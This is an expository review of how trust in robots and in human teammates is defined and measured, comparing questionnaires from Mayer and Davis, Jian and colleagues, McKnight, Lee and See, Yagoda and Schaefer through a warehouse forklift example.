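# Trust in robots and trust in human teammates: how it is measured and what drives it

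## What it means to trust a teammate, human or robot

Human–robot interaction is the study of how people work and live with machines that sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act. Researchers who study trust in this field want to know when and why people are willing to depend on a robot, and whether the same things make them willing to depend on a human colleague. They mostly measure trust with questionnaires, which participants fill in after working with a robot or watching one. Many of these questionnaires are based on older research on trust between people in organisations, or on trust in automated equipment such as autopilots and plant controllers.

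*Mortal vs. Machine* (2025), a paper on comparing trust in people and in robots, uses the example of two forklifts in a warehouse, one driven by a person and the other driving itself. Suppose a worker who loads pallets near both rates the robot lower than her colleague. The robot may have a performance deficit, meaning that it does the task badly, for example by dropping pallets or stalling at corners. Or there may be a priority clash, meaning that she and the robot differ on what the task should put first. The robot may move every pallet without a scratch, but at a speed and a distance from people's feet that she would never choose. Better sensors won't resolve a priority clash; somebody has to change what the robot optimises. Her manager therefore needs to know which problem explains the low rating, but according to the paper, existing questionnaires cannot cleanly distinguish the two.

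### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

A low rating could also mean several things before anyone gets to its causes, since people use the word "trust" for at least four.

- Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to monitor or control them.
- Perceived trustworthiness is the set of beliefs about a trustee (here, either forklift driver) that lead a trustor (the worker) to trust.
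- Reliance is the observable act of leaving a task or decision to another.
- Acceptance is the willingness to have and use a robot. Researchers usually measure it as a stated intention.

The definition of trust is a shortened form of the one that *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gave for relations between people at work. Each of the four can occur without the others. The worker may find the robot trustworthy, believing that it drives well and has sensible priorities, but not trust it enough to let it out of her sight, because she is wary of everyone. Another worker trusts the robot enough to turn his back on it but never relies on it, because the shift plan keeps it in a different aisle.

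People can rely on a robot without trusting it. If a warehouse replaces an old forklift with a robot, the workers have to rely on the robot to bring pallets, whatever they think of it. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar case between people, in which an employee works smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her interests. To an observer, this looks like trust. Accepting a robot is also different from trusting it. A worker may vote to buy the robot because it takes over the night shift, but still watch it closely. She may also oppose a robot she would trust to drive near her, because it could replace a friend who drives another forklift.

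Studies of real people show the same gaps. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on automation in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the correlation across people between trust and dependence (their word for reliance) was quite low on average. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human teaching staff more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, partly because social barriers kept them from asking a person.

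Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Robots*, tracked people's eyes while a human hand, a humanoid robot hand or a three-fingered gripper pointed. Participants used the human and humanoid hands' pointing as a cue but ignored the gripper's, although all three were equally reliable. Their trust ratings were not directly associated with whether they used the cue. In a simulated emergency that the paper also describes, the overwhelming majority of people still followed a robot when the alarm sounded, even though they could say that it had guided them badly before.

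In their influential review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator who trusts the automation may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it's worth. So a manager who counts how often workers hand a job to the robot is measuring reliance, which is useful to know but isn't the same as trust.

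### Ability, benevolence, integrity

Mayer and colleagues built their model by reducing some two dozen earlier accounts of what leads people to trust to three beliefs about the trustee. Ability is the belief that the trustee can do the task well. It is specific to a domain, so the worker may think the human driver is superb with a forklift but hopeless with an angry customer. Benevolence is the belief that the trustee wants to do good to the trustor. In this case, it means the driver is attached to this particular worker, beyond what he gets out of it. Integrity is the belief that the trustee adheres to principles the trustor finds acceptable. If the driver faithfully followed the principle of speed at any cost, the worker would still rate his integrity low because she finds that principle unacceptable.

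A teammate's ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. A driver might slow down for a teammate because he likes her, slow down for everybody because he thinks it right, or mean to slow down but lack the skill. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a potential mentor who is highly skilled and whose honesty nobody doubts. A junior employee may still hesitate to confess a mistake to him, because he has no particular attachment to her and might use the information to benefit the company at her expense.

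Besides these beliefs, the model includes one trait of the trustor, the propensity to trust, which is a general willingness to trust others that stays stable across situations. It matters most at the start, when the worker knows nothing about the new driver. The driver's integrity matters next, because the worker can learn about it from third parties. Evidence of benevolence takes longer to gather, so benevolence should matter more as the two get to know each other.

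Mayer and colleagues propose that a person decides whether to act on her trust by comparing it with the risk she perceives in the situation. Her estimate of that risk leaves out her view of the trustee. If her trust exceeds the risk, she takes the chance. When the same driver carries a stack of glass across a wet floor, she may step out of the aisle even though her opinion of him has not changed. The outcome then influences the three beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

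The 1995 model covers trust only in an identifiable party who seems to the trustor to act and react with volition. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, repeat that the trustee must be "perceived to act with volition". A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but on this account he does not trust the weather, because he is not making himself vulnerable to another party.

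The robotic forklift falls somewhere between the human driver, who clearly meets the condition, and the rain, which clearly doesn't. It picks routes, and it either gives way to the worker or doesn't. Lee and See hold that automation lacks intentionality. This is a problem because loyalty, benevolence and shared values, the most central elements of trust between people, all depend on it. They add that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may read motives into it anyway, more so as it grows sophisticated and starts to talk.

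The condition depends on what the trustor perceives, so inspecting the robot's software cannot show whether it is met. Two workers in the same aisle could perceive the robot differently, and the model would then apply to only one of them.

An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See describe, suggests that believing a partner is human changes what drives people's decisions to rely on it. Participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. Their decisions to hand over to the supposed human depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to others. Their decisions to hand over to the automatic controller did not, and followed their trust in the partner more closely.

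### How a trust questionnaire works

The 1999 study turned the model into a questionnaire and reported how well the questionnaire performed. Mayer and Davis surveyed the production staff of a small plastics manufacturer in the rural American Midwest three times over 14 months, with 166 to 193 people each time. The trustee was the firm's top management.

A questionnaire of this kind consists of items, usually statements such as "Top management is well qualified". Respondents rate each one on a scale, in this case five points from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some items are worded so that agreement indicates low trust, and the researcher reverses those scores before combining them with the rest. A subscale is a group of items that the researcher averages to measure one belief. Mayer and Davis used six items for ability, five for benevolence, six for integrity and four for trust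 itself.

Respondents might not distinguish between the beliefs that the theory separates. They might simply like or dislike management and answer all 21 items accordingly. Factor analysis checks this by looking at which answers rise and fall together. Mayer and Davis compared a model in which one underlying attitude drives every answer with a model that has four, one for each subscale. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, the one-attitude model scored 0.88 in the second survey and 0.89 in the third, while the four-attitude model scored 0.96 and 0.94. Respondents did distinguish between the beliefs, but their scores for ability and integrity still correlated at 0.66 in the second survey and 0.74 in the third. Only the variation that the two scores don't share can help researchers separate a complaint about performance from a complaint about principles.

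Internal consistency is the degree to which the items in one subscale agree with each other. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and rises with both the number of items and the correlation between them. In the second survey, alpha was between 0.82 and 0.87 for the three beliefs, which is respectable, but only 0.59 for trust. Mayer and Davis mainly blame the shortness of the trust scale, but the same four items had reached 0.82 in an earlier study, so length cannot fully explain the low value. The 1995 paper had already identified trust as the hardest part of the model to measure, because a question about willingness to be vulnerable can easily end up measuring something else.

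A scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of such scales, divides validity into three kinds. A scale has content validity if its items cover the belief and nothing else. It has construct validity, which the review treats as the main criterion, if the score reflects that belief rather than something similar, such as general liking. It has criterion validity if the score correlates with something outside the questionnaire, which for the forklift might be how often the worker presses the stop button.

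According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, many trust questionnaires mix questions about trust as an attitude (Lee and See's definition) with questions about trust as an intention (Mayer and colleagues' definition).

The study at the plastics firm also partly tested the model. Between the second and third surveys, the firm introduced a new appraisal system, and employees went through it in an order based on the month they had joined. Average trust in management rose from 2.87 to 3.24 among the 22 employees who had gone through it, compared with 2.94 to 2.97 among the 57 who had not. In a separate analysis of the third survey, opinions of the appraisal system were linked to trust entirely through the three beliefs, as the model predicts. But none of the three beliefs rose significantly on its own in the group with the new system, so the study supports the model as a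 whole better than it supports any one part.

### Fifty-four teams and their robots

In *Trusting Robots in Teams*, Sangseok You and Lionel Robert (2019) tested whether a worker's trust in a robot is the same attitude as her trust in a human colleague. If it is, one questionnaire about "the team" could measure both. They put 108 people into 54 pairs and gave each person a remote-controlled Lego robot. One partner's robot carried five small water bottles to a halfway point, the other's carried them to the finish, and the three fastest teams won money.

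Some pairs, chosen at random, first built their own robots. Others chose a team name and wore matching basketball jerseys, with infant clothes in the same colours for the robots. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Afterwards, all participants rated both robots and their human teammate on items from research on trust between people.

Building the robots raised trust in them from 2.42 to 2.76 on a five-point scale but did not change trust in the human teammate. Names and jerseys raised trust in the human teammate from 3.61 to 3.98, but had no reliable effect on trust in the robots unless the team had also built them.

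The first conclusion that You and Robert draw is that trust in robots raises performance and trust in teammates raises satisfaction. Teams that trusted their robots more finished faster (a standardised coefficient of −0.27 on time), while trust in the teammate did not significantly predict speed. Trust in the teammate predicted satisfaction with the teamwork, at 0.34, but trust in the robots did not.

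The study's design cannot support that conclusion. The teams heard their finishing time before they filled in the questionnaire, so finishing quickly may have increased their trust, rather than trust making them faster. The contrast is also weaker than it sounds. The coefficient for trust in teammates on speed was −0.23, nearly the same as the −0.27 for robots; with 54 teams, only one happened to reach statistical significance. Operators also steered these robots, so it is odd that one questionnaire item was about wishing for "a good way to oversee the work of this team member". You and Robert themselves warn against generalising from one study with one type of robot and one task.

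The randomised part gives more reliable evidence for measuring the two kinds of trust separately. An exercise that raised trust in the robots did not raise trust in the person, and one that raised trust in the person did not, by itself, raise trust in the robots.

The Mortal vs. Machine (MvM) model aims to measure trust in humans and trust in robots separately while still allowing the two to be compared. Its ten-item questionnaire rates both people and robots on ability, which includes reliability, and on value congruence, the belief that the trustee weighs evidence, constraints and objectives as the trustor would. *Mortal vs. Machine* leaves out benevolence. For a warehouse manager, a low ability score suggests a performance problem, while a low value congruence score suggests conflicting priorities.

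## Questionnaires written for human colleagues and for automation

Without the MvM questionnaire, a researcher comparing the two forklifts could take a questionnaire about people and replace each mention of a person with "the robot", or take one about automated equipment and rewrite it for the human driver. Either change would alter what some of the items measure, even if it looks small.

### Asking a manager's questions about a machine

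Mayer and Davis took their items from a longer set they had developed with a colleague for a study of veterinary clinics. In those clinics, trust in a member of staff helped to predict whether vets would hand over risky tasks, such as giving an anaesthetic. The managers of the plastics firm worried about the survey's length, so Mayer and Davis cut the 35 items on ability, benevolence and integrity to the 17 that expressed each belief most clearly.

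The ability items mostly suit a robot. If "the robot" replaces "top management" in "Top management is very capable of performing its job," a worker still knows what to look for. An item about having "much knowledge about the work that needs done" fits less well. A worker may accept that a robotic forklift has a map of the warehouse but doubt that it knows anything about the work.

The benevolence items cause more trouble. One is "Top management is very concerned about my welfare". The worker might strongly disagree that the robot is concerned about her welfare because it often nearly hits her, or because forklifts don't have concerns, however safely they drive. She would answer 1 in either case. Another item is that management "would not knowingly do anything to hurt me". She could agree completely because a forklift doesn't know anything, which would give the robot the highest benevolence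 score on that item.

The integrity items change in different ways when they are applied to a robot. "Top management's actions and behaviors are not very consistent" becomes a question about whether the robot does the same thing each time, which is reliability, and MvM counts that as part of ability. "I like top management's values" comes closest to a question about priorities, and the worker can answer it if she takes the robot's values to be whatever it puts first. "Top management has a strong sense of justice" has no obvious meaning for a forklift. An average of all six items would therefore mix complaints about how well the robot works with complaints about its priorities, and would include some guesses about what the items mean.

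Even the four items on trust itself have to be adapted carefully for robots. One is about wishing for "a good way to keep an eye on top management", and agreeing with it counts as lower trust. A worker whose job is to supervise the robot would agree with the robot version no matter how much she trusts it. Another item is about being willing to let management have "complete control over my future in this company". A robot forklift has no such power, so the researcher has to choose something else to put at stake, and the item is easier to agree with when less is at stake.

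At the plastics firm, trust was most strongly linked to beliefs about integrity and benevolence, which are the hardest to ask about a robot. Mayer and Davis's analysis of the third survey linked opinions of the appraisal system to trust entirely through beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity. Each extra point of integrity went with 0.30 points more trust, compared with 0.23 for benevolence and 0.15 for ability.

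The same survey measured both the beliefs and trust, so the analysis can't show that the beliefs came first. Employees who already trusted management may have rated everything about it more favorably. But if the figures are even roughly right, a questionnaire limited to ability would have missed much of the basis for these employees' trust.

### A scale made from words

By the 1990s, engineers had questionnaires about trust in automation, but each research group chose items to suit its own theory, and some borrowed them from research on romantic partners. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) tried to build a scale from the words people associate with trust, and to find out whether those words differ for trust in people and trust in machines. They ran three studies and published them as a journal article in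 2000.

In the first study, seven graduate students of linguistics or English wrote down what they understood by trust and distrust. The researchers had also collected 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri, which the students sorted as positively related to trust, negatively related or unrelated. The researchers added 38 words from the students' descriptions and removed irrelevant and ambiguous ones, such as "assertion", which some students considered positive and others negative. They report removing 60 words and keeping 96, although 138 plus 38 minus 60 is 116.

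Next, 120 people rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or distrust. They were divided into six groups, each considering either trust or distrust toward people, automated systems or no particular target. For people, the five words closest to trust were "trustworthy", "honesty", "loyalty", "reliability" and "integrity". For automated systems, they were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honor" and "familiarity".

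For each target, Jian and colleagues kept the ten words with the strongest positive link to trust and the ten with the strongest negative link. Because the lists overlapped, this left 30 words, 15 positive and 15 negative. "Integrity" remained but "benevolence" and "competence" did not, so two of the three beliefs in Mayer and colleagues' model were gone, at least by name, before anyone wrote the questionnaire items.

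In the last study, 30 people rated how similar the words in each of the 435 possible pairs of these 30 words were, from "totally different" to "almost the same". The task took between one and two hours. Ten people rated the words for trust in general, ten for trust in people and ten for trust in machines. The researchers then used cluster analysis, which repeatedly joins the most similar words or groups of words, to produce a tree for each target with related words close together. The order of the words in the tree for people correlated at 0.89 with the order in the tree for machines. The order for trust in general correlated at 0.84 with the order for people and 0.88 with the order for machines.

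These correlations are less impressive than they look. All three trees separate the 15 distrust words from the 15 trust words and list the distrust words first. That would produce a correlation of about 0.75 even if the order within each half were random. The order also depends partly on how the software draws the tree, since it can swap the two branches at any join without changing the groups.

The 120 people also gave less extreme distrust ratings when they thought about other people. Trust and distrust ratings had a correlation of −0.95 or −0.96 for every target, but for each point that a word gained on trust, it lost 0.79 points on distrust of people and 1.01 points on distrust of machines. Jian and colleagues suggest that participants found it unpleasant to think about distrusting a person. If workers feel the same about a colleague, they may be slower to call the colleague deceptive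 than to call a robot deceptive, even when they trust both equally.

The studies suggest that people use similar words to describe trust in people and trust in machines. They don't show that a trust score of 5 means the same for a robot as for a person, because participants rated words and never rated an actual person or machine. For example, a worker may call a forklift dependable if it starts every morning, but call a colleague dependable only if he covers for her when she is ill. To compare the scores, researchers would need to establish measurement invariance, which means that equal beliefs about a person and a robot produce equal scores.

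Jian and colleagues turned the clusters into 12 statements about "the system", which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is dependable", "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system". Turning clusters into statements removed much of their original meaning. For example, "The system is reliable" stands for a cluster of six words: "honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love".

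### Later tests of the automation scale

This scale became the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that at least 100 reports had used the scale without changes, and gave evidence that it skews ratings towards the positive end. The skew does little harm when an experimenter uses the scale to compare two groups, as long as it raises both averages equally. It does more harm when a researcher treats any score above the midpoint as evidence of trust, or compares the score with one from a different questionnaire about a human.

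George Mason University's database of human–robot interaction scales checks how carefully researchers developed each scale. The Jian scale meets 6 of its 13 criteria (46%). The expert reviewers object that the original paper does not define trust or explain how words became statements, and they could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. They also noticed that the word groups behind the statements seem to match the clusters for trust in people, although the scale is for machines. This is probably a labelling mistake. In the 1998 report, the written description of the machine clusters fits the diagram labelled as trust between people, so the labels of two diagrams may have been swapped.

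Researchers have disagreed for longer about whether to reverse the five distrust items and average all 12 into one score. Doing so treats distrust as a low level of trust, which Jian and colleagues inferred from the strong negative correlation between their word ratings. But a person can have a mixed opinion of a robot even if the two words are opposites. A worker may find the robotic forklift completely reliable and still be wary of it because it always passes too close to her feet. Her average score would be near the middle of the scale, close to that of a colleague who has no opinion either way.

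Factor analyses have since found that the distrust items and the trust items form two related groups. Spain and colleagues (2008) found this among 60 students who did a monitoring task with an automated aid. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) reported the same result from 503 questionnaires completed by 91 people in six US Army studies, in which people and an autonomous agent looked for targets in a simulated environment. The two groups of items correlated at 0.56, or at 0.69 with only one questionnaire per person. The item about familiarity fitted worst, which is not surprising, since a worker can become familiar with a machine because it often breaks down.

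Wright and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately. They support this with data from 20 people who worked with the agent under four conditions. People who thought the agent made more errors rated it lower on the trust items in all four conditions, but significantly higher on the distrust items in only one. With only 20 people, though, a real link can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The items may also form two groups because all the distrust items are negatively worded, and people may respond differently to negative wording whatever they think of the machine.

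In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) also found two groups and could not rule out the explanation about wording. They still concluded that the scale is fit for use with current AI systems, after testing it more broadly than earlier researchers had. In their first study, 270 Americans each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps to choose a phone plan, or an app that diagnoses illnesses. The system performed well in some versions and badly in others. Scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher when it performed well. A second study, with another 270 people, replaced the medical app with one for booking flights and varied integrity, meaning whether the system acted fairly and in line with its user's goals. The difference there was 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

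In both studies, the scores also predicted whether people intended to use the system, after accounting for age, gender, education and general attitudes to machines. This evidence is limited because "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are nearly the same statement, and because people had only read about the systems and had nothing at stake. The scores were mostly unrelated to people's general willingness to trust other humans, which is a more informative result. In Mayer and colleagues' model, that willingness is one of the sources of trust, so trust in AI may have partly different sources.

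Both poor performance and low integrity lower the scale's average. McGrath and colleagues consider this a strength, but it is a weakness for the warehouse manager, who cannot tell from the average whether the problem is a performance deficit or a clash of priorities. The three-item short version they developed has the same problem. People rate only how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. These items were among those that best matched the overall score and people's intentions. None of them is about integrity, but in a study with 180 people the average still fell when the assistant had low integrity.

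The three answers were also almost interchangeable (Cronbach's alpha was 0.97), so people probably rated the assistant as less reliable when its only fault was that it didn't act in their interest. If workers do the same, a low reliability rating is not clear evidence that a robot works badly. That would be a problem for any scale that uses reliability to diagnose a performance deficit, including MvM.

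### Functionality, helpfulness and reliability

Researchers in information systems, who study how people and organisations use software, avoided asking whether machines are benevolent by replacing the beliefs that trust questionnaires measure. In *Trust in a specific technology* (2011), Harrison McKnight and three colleagues argued that trust in a technology itself, and not just in the people behind it, shapes what users believe and do. They wrote that technologies "cannot 'care' about the trustor or have 'integrity' because they lack volition" (quoted in Pitts and Motamedi, *Understanding Human-AI Trust in Education*, 2025).

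Their model therefore replaces ability in Mayer and colleagues' model with functionality, benevolence with helpfulness, and integrity with reliability. Functionality is the belief that the technology has the features one needs. Helpfulness is the belief that it gives users adequate help, such as a help menu, and reliability is the belief that it works consistently.

People can answer questions about these beliefs without attributing motives to software. For example, they can rate how useful a help menu is without assuming that it wants them to succeed. But replacing integrity with reliability leaves out part of what integrity covers. Integrity depends on whether a trustee sticks to its principles and whether the trustor accepts those principles, while reliability corresponds only to the first. A robotic forklift that takes every corner at the same alarming speed is highly reliable. If a human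 driver did the same on principle, a worker could give him a low rating for integrity, but the technology scale has no item for her objection to the robot, unless she misuses one about functionality.

The new beliefs appear to be distinct from the old ones. In *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, Lankton and McKnight (2008) collected users' ratings of Facebook on all six beliefs. If the new beliefs were only the old ones reworded for software, with helpfulness replacing benevolence, for example, each pair should have merged into one. Instead, a model with six separate beliefs fitted the answers best. Users could apparently distinguish Facebook's helpfulness from its benevolence and give an opinion on both.

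Both human-like beliefs (ability, benevolence and integrity) and system-like beliefs (functionality, helpfulness and reliability) predict how people respond to technology, so researchers needed a rule for choosing between them. In *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, Tripp, McKnight and Lankton (2011) proposed that the human-like beliefs should matter more for technologies that seem more human, and the system-like beliefs for those that seem less human. They compared Facebook, which they considered the most human-like, with a recommendation agent and the database program Microsoft Access.

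Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015), in *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, developed this into two studies of Facebook and Access. In one study, each set of beliefs had stronger effects on the outcomes when it matched how human the technology seemed. In the other, they examined what makes a technology seem human and found that Facebook and Access differed in social presence (the sense of dealing with another social being) and in how much they allow people to interact socially.

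The matching rule is plausible, but a comparison of two technologies is weak evidence for it. Facebook and Access differ in much more than how human they seem. People mostly use Facebook for pleasure and Access for work, and Facebook is full of other people, so a user who rates it as benevolent may be thinking of her friends. The outcomes in this line of research are also self-reports, such as how useful people find the software and whether they intend to keep using it, so a questionnaire that predicts them better isn't necessarily a better measure of trust.

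Choosing between the two kinds of questionnaire is harder for AI chatbots, because they hold conversations but are software. In Pitts and Motamedi's survey of 229 undergraduates, human-like beliefs had the stronger influence only on students' willingness to trust the chatbot. System-like beliefs better predicted whether students found it useful and intended to use it, and the two sets had similar effects on enjoyment. Pitts and Motamedi had expected human-like beliefs to have the stronger influence on every outcome.

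Pitts and Motamedi conclude that trust in AI is a distinct form of trust that neither set captures. A simpler explanation is that each set best predicted the outcomes it most resembles. Someone who thinks a chatbot has the right functions will naturally call it useful, and someone who thinks it's honest and well-meaning will naturally say she is willing to trust it. Under either explanation, researchers can't rely on how human a technology seems to choose one set for every purpose.

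Even a perfect matching rule would prevent the comparison the warehouse manager wants. The driver would get a score for benevolence and the robot a score for helpfulness, and the difference between those scores would be meaningless. A bi-referent scale avoids this problem because people can answer its items about a human or a robot without rewording. But its designers have to leave out any belief that makes sense for only one of the two, or accept that some respondents will guess.

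### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See instead looked for categories broad enough to cover both people and automation. They sorted the beliefs from fourteen earlier accounts of trust, most of them about people, into three bases of trust that Lee and Moray had identified for automation in 1992. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably, predictably and competently it does it. Process is how it works, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why it exists and whether people are using it as its designers intended.

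In this scheme, ability falls under performance, integrity under process, and benevolence under purpose. The worker judges the robot's performance by the pallets it has delivered or dropped. She judges its process by what she knows about how it chooses a route and when it brakes, and its purpose by what she thinks its makers built it to do.

Purpose and benevolence match least closely of the three pairs. Lee and See define purpose by the designers' intent, but they also write that it reflects a perception that the trustee has "a positive orientation towards the trustor". The first doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose a manufacturer designed the forklift to move as many pallets per hour as possible, and the warehouse uses it for exactly that. The forklift is serving its intended purpose, but that purpose is no evidence of goodwill towards the worker in the aisle.

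Designers can also have genuine goodwill toward workers without giving them much reason to rely on it. For example, a manager might use a robot designed to protect workers for a job that its designers never considered.

Lee and See also describe benevolence differently from Mayer and colleagues, for whom a benevolent trustee wants to do good to the trustor. Lee and See describe it as the extent to which the trustee's intentions and motives are in line with the trustor's. This is much closer to value congruence, and they list "generalized value congruence", a term from Sitkin and Roth, under purpose. But two drivers can agree that safety comes before speed without caring about each other, and a driver who cares deeply about the worker may disagree with her about how much risk a deadline justifies.

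A single score for purpose would combine value congruence and benevolence, which the MvM model separates by keeping the first and dropping the second. It would also miss some complaints about priorities. If the worker objects to how the robot trades speed against distance from people, she could be objecting to its process, because its algorithms don't achieve her goals, or to its purpose, because its makers built it for speed. The manager might need to change a setting in the first case and buy a different robot in the second.

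People infer some of these beliefs from others. Lee and See point out that someone who watches automation perform will draw conclusions about how it works, and then use those to infer what its designers wanted. The worker sees the forklift brake late and decides that its designers put speed first, when the real cause may be a worn brake pad. People may make such inferences even when a questionnaire asks about performance and priorities separately. This is one possible explanation for why ratings of different beliefs tend to rise and fall together, as they did in Mayer and Davis's third survey, where ratings of the three beliefs correlated at 0.73 to 0.78.

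Lee and See also distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in one of its functions. The worker may trust the robot to lift a pallet but not to steer around her. When every item is about "the system", as in Jian and colleagues' scale, she has to combine these opinions in each answer, and no later analysis can separate them.

The table compares the questionnaires with Lee and See's framework, which sorts beliefs but has no questionnaire items. Researchers have also written questionnaires specifically for robots.

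| Source | What it asks about | Trustee | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and Davis | Ability, benevolence, integrity and willingness to be vulnerable | Top management | Any way to answer that an item makes no sense for the trustee |
| Jian and colleagues | Trust and distrust, in 12 items that usually produce one score | An automated system | A definition of trust, and separate scores for performance and priorities |
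| McGrath and colleagues, short version | Confidence, reliability and trust, in three items | An AI assistant | Direct questions about integrity, harm or goodwill |
| *Trust in a specific technology* | Functionality, helpfulness and reliability | A particular technology | Motives, and whether the user accepts the technology's priorities |
| Lankton and colleagues | Human-like and system-like beliefs, to see which predict outcomes better | Facebook and Microsoft Access | A single set of beliefs for comparing human-like and machine-like trustees |
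| Lee and See | Performance, process and purpose, as categories without items | Automation, by analogy with people | A distinction between goodwill and value congruence |

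## Questionnaires written for robots

Lankton and colleagues studied trust in Facebook and Microsoft Access, where physical safety was not a concern. A robot has a body that can injure people, and it decides at least some of its own movements. A questionnaire about automated systems in general may therefore leave out physical safety, which could be a worker's main worry about a robotic forklift. Some robots also talk or have a face, which gives people more reason to judge them as they would a person.

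In her master's thesis, *What! You Want Me to Trust a Robot?*, Yagoda (2011) objected that researchers measured trust in automation and then "arbitrarily applied" it to robots. She sorted technologies by how intelligent and how automated they are. A hammer is neither, so people trust it if it performs. A refrigerator runs by itself, so its functions matter too. With more intelligent technology, trust also depends on whether the user understands the machine and, for a robot, whether it understands the task, its surroundings and the user. A forklift with flawless steering and brakes is still dangerous if it doesn't recognise a worker crouching behind a pallet.

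To build a scale for robots, Yagoda drew up a list of topics and asked 11 experts in human–robot interaction how useful each was. Some wanted an "N/A" option, partly because not every robot team has the same roles. She and her supervisor, Douglas Gillan, published the scale in 2012. The blank form, *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale*, has 37 statements and an N/A option. Only the last eight, such as "The navigation capabilities are consistent", are about the machine and its controls. The others cover the human operator, the supervisor, the team's planning and communication, the surroundings, the task and the respondent's own knowledge.

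This breadth suits Yagoda's example of a search-and-rescue drone, where an operator, a mission specialist and a flight director have to work together. It is less useful to the warehouse manager, because a worker who distrusts the forklift but admires her supervisor could have the same average score as a colleague with the opposite opinions. According to the HRI Scale Database's *HRI trust scale* entry, the scale meets 10 of the 13 criteria that George Mason University's reviewers use, compared with 6 for the Jian scale. One of the three criteria it fails is that the items should capture trust as the scale's authors define it.

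### Trust as a percentage

Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (TPS-HRI), published in 2016, is mostly about the robot itself. Schaefer used experiments and expert reviews to cut more than 150 candidate items to 40. Each item completes the question "What % of the time will this robot…", and people answer with a number from 0 to 100. The researcher reverses the scores for unfavourable items, such as "malfunction", and averages all the answers into a percentage trust score.

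The table sorts the 40 items in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) entry by subject. Schaefer also proposed a 14-item short form, but the database's reviewers could identify only 11 of its items in her paper. Those 11 are in italics.

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Performance | Incompetent; *dependable*; *reliable*; *unresponsive*; *predictable*; led astray by unexpected changes; *act consistently*; function successfully; malfunction; require frequent maintenance; have errors; perform better than a novice; *meet the needs of the mission or task*; *perform exactly as instructed*; perform many functions at one time; *follow directions* |
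| Judgement | Possess adequate decision-making capability; make sensible decisions; know friend from foe |
| Communication | Clearly communicate; openly communicate; *provide feedback*; *provide appropriate information*; *communicate with people* |
| Teamwork and manner | Considered part of the team; act as part of the team; work best with a team; a good teammate; supportive; friendly; pleasant |
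| Safety and principles | Responsible; protect people; warn people of potential risks; work in close proximity with people; keep classified information secure; tell the truth |
| The robot's nature | Autonomous; conscious; lifelike |

Performance items make up the largest group, and an even larger share of the short form. The items on teamwork and manner sound the most social, although "tell the truth" and "conscious" also suit a person better than a machine.

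None of the 40 items is about priorities or trade-offs. "Make sensible decisions" comes closest, but a worker could give the robot a low percentage because it chooses slow routes or because it passes too close to people. A forklift instructed to put speed first would earn 100% on "perform exactly as instructed", even if the worker objected to that priority. If the manager makes the robot slow down near people, the worker's rating for "protect people" may go up while her rating for meeting the needs of the task goes down. The average could then stay the same even though the robot's priorities have changed.

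Percentages work well for events that people can count. If the forklift completes 95 of every 100 trips, a researcher can compare the worker's estimate with the record. It is less clear what it means for a robot to be conscious 30% of the time. A percentage also leaves out how much harm each failure does. A robot vacuum cleaner and a forklift that both malfunction 2% of the time would get the same score on that item, even though the vacuum cleaner would only be a nuisance and the forklift could kill someone.

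Researchers who use the TPS-HRI often change it. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports using the 14-item form with 30 students and a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks. Only six items on the paper's printed list are among the 11 that the database identifies. The list also includes "friendly", "pleasant" and "supportive", and has "acts responsibly" twice. Students chose from five levels of agreement instead of giving percentages, and "strongly agree" stood for 81–100% of the time. This format cannot distinguish a robot that someone considers reliable 81% of the time from one they consider reliable 99.9% of the time.

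The choice of items affected the trust score. Average trust was 76.5 after the robot delivered a brick and 57.0 after it failed, then rose to 65.6 when it displayed a sad face and apologised. After the apology, ratings of its warmth and communication returned to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. A questionnaire with fewer items about friendliness would probably have shown a smaller recovery.

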